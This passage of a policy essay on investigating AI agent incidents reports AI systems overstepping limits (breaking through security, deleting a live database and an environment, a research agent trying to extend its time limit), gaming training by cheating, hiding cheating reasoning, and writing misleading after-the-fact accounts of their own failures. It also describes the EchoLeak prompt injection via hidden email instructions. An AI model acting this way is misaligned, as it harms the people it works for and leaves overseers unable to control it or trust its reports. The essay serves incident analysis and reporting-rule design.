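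OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the incident and to stronger safeguards. His reply is partly persuasive, since an industry-wide fault is unlikely to come from one company's bad management. But it also helps California, because it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a behaviour that laboratories widely recognise.

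No court has yet tested these allegations. Of all the explanations, the lawsuit focuses most on who set the conditions and what they knew. The state has less reason to establish why carrying on seemed sensible to the staff involved, because an understandable mistake would not help its case. The lawsuit also covers only the company, whereas an AcciMap would include whether any regulator had required OpenAI to report the earlier incidents.

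Officials can also look for the cause in the wrong place. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announced the support of 15 states, described OpenAI as having "released" the model, but OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research model. An investigator who thinks of a release will examine the checks that OpenAI makes before launching a product. Those checks existed, but the gap in protection was during testing, before any launch.

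### The case for taking the model's behaviour seriously

Critics of the "rogue" explanation can overcorrect. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues write that model outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". This is true of any machine in a sense, but it does not tell an investigator which decisions mattered. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. Nobody had decided to teach them to communicate elsewhere, so interviewing managers would not have revealed this link, and somebody had to study the models to find it.

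Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, makes the point from the perspective of someone who studies software failures. His main lesson from the Hugging Face incident is that agents can behave in ways no human would have expected. A colleague who broke through the company's security to finish a routine task would seem unreasonable, and people plan their safeguards around reasonable colleagues. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* similarly criticises those who played down what the models had done, calling it the first publicly known attack of its kind by autonomous agents. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.)

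Smaller versions of this behaviour had appeared elsewhere. Passi and Singh describe an agent for automating research, built by Sakana AI in 2024, that tried to extend its own time limit when its experiments ran too long. Attributing everything at OpenAI to poor management would make it hard to explain why a different company's agent had also tried to get round a limit.

OpenAI's evidence supports blaming both the model and the arrangement around it. Cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training rewarded it, which suggests the model was a cause. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part, so the same conditions did not always produce the same behaviour. But when OpenAI later tested a model in its ChatGPT customer setting, with that product's instructions and controls, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure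 fell more than a hundredfold. This comparison is close to a controlled but-for test, and it shows how much the surrounding arrangement mattered.

The two kinds of cause also need different remedies. Better monitoring would have caught these agents, but a company that relies on it must keep it running everywhere, even where nobody expects trouble. An agent that stops and asks when a task looks impossible would be safer however it was supervised, but its developer can't be certain the training will work in new situations. OpenAI is working on both. Amazon's statement mentions only controls on people and permissions, so it is unclear whether anyone examined why Kiro chose to change an environment by deleting it.

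Hochstein expects companies to let agents respond first when a computer system fails, and to call a person only if the agents can't repair it. The person would arrive late and face a problem too hard for the agents, along with further damage from their attempts to fix it. Whether she could have seen the danger would depend partly on what the company had chosen to show her and partly on whether anyone understood what the agents were trying to do.

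## What records does an investigation need, and do reporting rules ask for them?

Most of what outsiders know about those four incidents comes from companies and customers who chose what to publish, and their accounts leave gaps about how people were supervising the agents. An investigator with access to the people and computers involved could fill those gaps only if somebody had kept the right records.

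### Records of the agent

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the paper that proposed the category of "cognitive errors", sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups and links them to the evidence that would test them. System factors are in place before the agent starts a task, and include its training, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as its wording, the available tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent notices, understands, decides or acts. The researchers use the term for visible faults in behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

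For the lost database, an investigator might test one idea from each group:

| Factor | Possible finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | The system prompt treated deletion like any other command | The system prompt; change logs for the model and scaffolding |
| Contextual | The credential gave the agent more access than its task required | What the credential allowed, how the agent got it, and the state of the server before and after |
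| Cognitive | The agent mistook the live database for an old copy | The server output it received and anything it wrote before the request |

Complete logs often contain private information, so the researchers suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the rest for investigators. Logs may also be deleted before investigators need them. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If one of the invented company's near misses happened three months before the loss, the developer's log of it could be gone before anyone tried to compare the two. The researchers recommend longer storage where an agent could do more damage.

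The framework's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers found in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information shows that the scaffolding failed to filter out the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for a genuine request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those faults might need different repairs, and an investigator would need the logs and the model's written reasoning to tell them apart.

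The framework suits EchoLeak better than the lost database because EchoLeak involved no supervisor. The paper's appendix, which lists the factors in detail, has no entry for a human supervisor, the supervisor's workload or the organisation that deployed the agent. People appear mainly as the source of training feedback and unclear instructions, and the entry on time limits is about the agent's time. The main text mentions excessive access to tools, which would cover the broad credential, but the appendix does not.

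The paper cites HFACS as an example to learn from, including its levels for supervision and organisational influences. But it puts the agent where HFACS puts the operator, and the developer is the only organisation above the agent that it covers in any detail. It counts the developer's design choices as system factors. An investigator could apply the framework carefully and explain why the agent proposed the command, but still overlook how human oversight was arranged. The paper states that its list is not exhaustive, so an investigator could add the missing entries.

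### Records of the supervisor's job

The four questions about the supervisor's sight, time, power and working conditions call for records that an agent's log mostly lacks:

| Question | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| Could she see the danger? | The approval screen exactly as it appeared |
| Did she have time? | When she opened and answered each request; the length of the queue; her other duties |
| Did she have the power to stop it? | Her past refusals and what followed; the settings she could change |
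| Who set those conditions, and what did they know? | Staffing decisions, with dates and reasons; near-miss reports and who read them |

A log of commands is a poor substitute for a record of what the supervisor saw on screen. If the approval prompt showed only the first 80 characters of each command, and an instruction to delete files came after that, the log would include the deletion even though the supervisor never saw it.

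The agent's log can be just as misleading about time. Suppose a request arrives at 10:00, waits in the queue, and reaches the supervisor's screen at 10:06. She approves it eight seconds later. The agent's log shows a request and an approval about six minutes apart, which looks like plenty of time to read one command. Investigators would need a record of when she opened the request to see how briefly she looked at it, and a record of the queue's length to help explain why.

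That example also shows the danger of keeping only some of these records. Eight seconds looks careless to someone who does not know that 40 more requests were waiting. Detailed timing is also a form of workplace surveillance, and a company could use it to discipline reviewers instead of reducing their workload. In the Uber case, investigators could tell from the car's camera footage how long the safety driver looked away, but they needed other evidence to find out how rarely her managers checked such recordings.

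Records of past refusals help an investigator judge how much power the supervisor had to refuse commands. If she had refused 12 commands in the spring and a manager had then told her to stop holding up the developers, the investigator would have good reason to doubt that she felt free to use the "refuse" button on the day of the loss, even though it worked. The case for that doubt would be much weaker if she had regularly refused commands without any trouble.

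Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, come closer to covering the company's side. They want companies to record changes to safeguards, operating procedures and oversight structures when they happen, which should capture the decision to cut a reviewer. They also warn that too many alerts can tire the people who check them, but do not list a reviewer's workload or screen among the records to preserve.

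Near-miss reports deserve more attention than they get. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses involving AI, although other high-risk industries routinely track theirs. They cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Staff at the invented company logged two near misses. A record of who opened those reports would help show whether managers ignored a warning or never received it.

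### Can an agent explain what it did?

An investigator can ask the supervisor why she approved the command and ask the agent a similar question, which the agent will usually answer fluently. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, argue that behaviour which would be evidence of a person's intentions or beliefs is not reliable evidence of an agent's. They take no position on whether agents have an inner life, because even an investigator who believes they do would need a reason to think that an agent's words describe it accurately.

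Lasser-Chere and colleagues' argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and they offer their opening example only as an illustration. In 2023 Microsoft said that its Bing chatbot gave strange replies partly because long conversations could make the model "confused". They think this wording drew attention to remedies that would suit a confused person, such as shorter conversations, and away from automatic checks on the output. They concede that limiting conversation length was also defensible on technical grounds, and that they cannot show that different wording would have changed the engineering.

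People are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour, and hindsight or fear of losing her job could distort the supervisor's account. Investigators should check both her account and the agent's against other evidence, but they should be more cautious with the agent's because it can sound like a memory or a confession without being either.

When the agent wrote its explanation also matters. Reasoning it wrote before requesting the deletion is more useful than an answer to an investigator's question, because it cannot be a reaction to the accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of OpenAI models that wrote about cheating on a task before they did it. But written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. The paper also cites evidence that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. An investigator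 who finds no written plan to delete the database therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before treating that absence as evidence that the agent had no such plan.

Explanations that agents write afterwards are weaker evidence. The agents at PocketOS and Replit both wrote dramatic accounts of their failures that were partly wrong or doubtful. Investigators could check such an account by giving the same log to a different model and asking it why "it" deleted the data. If it produces much the same confession, the first agent's answer probably adds little to the log. A better check is to restore the system and change what the agent saw, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose.

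An agent's explanation is important evidence, even if it is false, when the supervisor might have relied on it. If the approval prompt had included the agent's description of the command, an investigator would need the exact wording to judge what the supervisor could have known.

### What European companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents, such as deaths and serious damage to property. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, sets out the deadlines. A provider has up to 15 days after learning of an incident, 10 if somebody has died, and two for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It can file an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system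 in any way that could affect later findings about the causes.

According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The article on incident reports has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the law did not postpone it. But the law did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect yet.

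Even when those rules apply, the invented company's loss would probably go unreported, because maintaining an ordinary company's servers is not one of the listed high-risk uses. Uber's crash would also fall outside the reporting rules, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that motor vehicles come under their own safety legislation.

The draft guidance applies the but-for test to the AI system's malfunction, and a probable link is enough. The link can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. However, the guidance excludes incidents that are due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". This gives the provider a reason to blame the supervisor, because it may not have to report an incident that it can attribute to her unexpected error. The authorities would then not hear about cases that might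 reveal a badly designed approval prompt.

A regulator could answer that her error was not unexpected. In Anthropic's experiment, 86.4% of testers failed to refuse a dangerous command, so a provider would struggle to argue that another such approval was unexpected. The Commission could also draw on the EU's medical device rules, which the guidance quotes in a footnote. Their definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features", meaning a mistake that the device's design encouraged.

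The European Commission has drafted a form for incidents that do qualify, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). The reporter describes in free text what went wrong and the "likely causality", and leaves root causes for the final report. The only question about the person operating the system is whether they were a "professional user" or something else. The form has no box for human error, which is an advantage, but it also has none for workload, staffing or screen design.

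The provider completes the section on causes. In the lost-database case, the provider would know how it designed the agent and the prompt, but the company that used the agent would have the staffing records and near-miss reports. A provider that did not ask for those records and reports could truthfully write that a professional user had approved the command. It would also have little incentive to criticise its own prompt.

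The form and the guidance could still change. The European Commission invited comments on both until November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and no final version of either seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models that pose a "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 amendments did not delay these rules. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the template's release to November 2025. Providers can use the template to show they have met their duty to report.

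The form's fields follow the EU's Code of Practice for such models. The Code's third draft, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes, required providers to report the chain of events behind an incident and a root-cause analysis, including the model's outputs and what contributed to them. These requirements should produce a good account of why an agent requested a deletion. The chain of events would include the supervisor's approval, but the quoted passage does not require the provider to explain it. The EU also had not described how to conduct the root-cause analysis, so a provider could decide for itself where to stop tracing causes.

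### The OECD and California

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published 29 criteria for incident reports as a non-binding common benchmark. Sidhu and colleagues describe them as more analytical than the Commission's approach. The person reporting an incident states whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, can choose categories such as human error, overreliance and intentional misuse, and can add detail about failures in the data, model or system. The criteria also cover how the system was being used by the organisation that deployed it and how much autonomy the system had.

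"Overreliance" is more informative than "human error" because it describes how the person was working with the machine, but it still attributes the problem to the person. The supervisor may have relied on the agent because nearly all of its commands were harmless and she had too little time to check them. A reporter could choose "overreliance" without mentioning either fact.

In California, causes come into the definition of what a developer must report. SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

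- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

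The developer has 15 days to report to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has since adopted the same definition. The fourth category usefully covers dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. The third applies only if somebody is injured, so a developer that repeatedly lost control of its agents in testing without injuring anyone would not have to report it under that heading. None of the four would cover the lost database. The definition also has no category for weak supervision, which could contribute to any of them.

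### What a "human error" box can do

A regulator might receive 100 reports of accidents just like the loss of the database. In each one, a supervisor with too many requests approved a command she could not easily understand, and the agent's credential was too broad. If the form required reporters to choose either "AI failure" or "human error" as the cause, and 70 chose human error, the regulator's annual summary would attribute 70% of the accidents to people, and the obvious remedy would be training.

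If the form also had boxes for workload, screen design and permissions, and reporters could tick as many as applied, the same 100 accidents could produce 100 ticks in each new box. The regulator would then have far more reason to recommend narrower permissions.

This example is invented, and nobody seems to have tested the effect with real reporting forms. The effect is consistent with the hacking experiments, in which people held the user less responsible when the story also included the AI's developer. A single box on a form can also have more influence than a long report. In the Uber case, the NTSB put the driver first in its statement of probable cause, even though most of its findings were about other matters. A database that stored only the first cause would omit the others.

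Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that avoids some of these problems. Its boxes for suspected causes include user behaviour, organisational context, and gaps in governance or policy, and reporters can tick several. They must also describe contributing factors in their own words. The staffing cut would clearly fit on this form. Workload and screen design would not have their own boxes, so they would appear only if the reporter mentioned them. More boxes could help, but each would make the form slower to complete. Reporters can also use a vague label such as "organisational context" to avoid giving a more specific answer.

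### The case for a short first report

A company does not yet know what happened during an emergency that is still unfolding. The EU's system is partly meant to give early warning of dangerous products, and a rough report within days serves that purpose better than a thorough one months later. Sidhu and colleagues therefore recommend that a first report contain only what the reporter can reasonably provide, marked as known, estimated or unknown, with fuller analysis to follow.

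The eight analyses of the Uber crash that relied on early evidence missed that Uber had stopped putting a second person in the car and that the software delayed braking by one second. If a form had required a definite cause within two weeks, the recorded cause would probably have been a distracted driver, which was true but left out much of the explanation. Early answers can also be hard to change once a company has committed to them.

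The weakness of the argument is that fuller analysis may never happen, or may happen after the evidence is gone. Insurers could apply some pressure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. That would give companies a financial reason to keep good records, though an insurer may care more about whether the policy covers the loss than about how the supervisor's job worked. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the proposal is not disinterested.

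Regulators could keep the first report short by asking less about causes and more about evidence. The draft EU guidance already warns providers about changing log files, sensor data and software, but does not mention staffing records or the supervisor's queue. In 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to order companies it supervises to retain documents. That power mainly applies to companies that develop both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, and generally would not extend to a separate business that bought the agent and cut its reviewers.

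A first report could instead include six yes-or-no questions about whether anyone saved records of the approval screen, the time taken over each decision, the queue, past refusals, staffing decisions and earlier warnings. The provider would have to ask its customer most of them. Answering them would take a few minutes and wouldn't involve deciding who was at fault.
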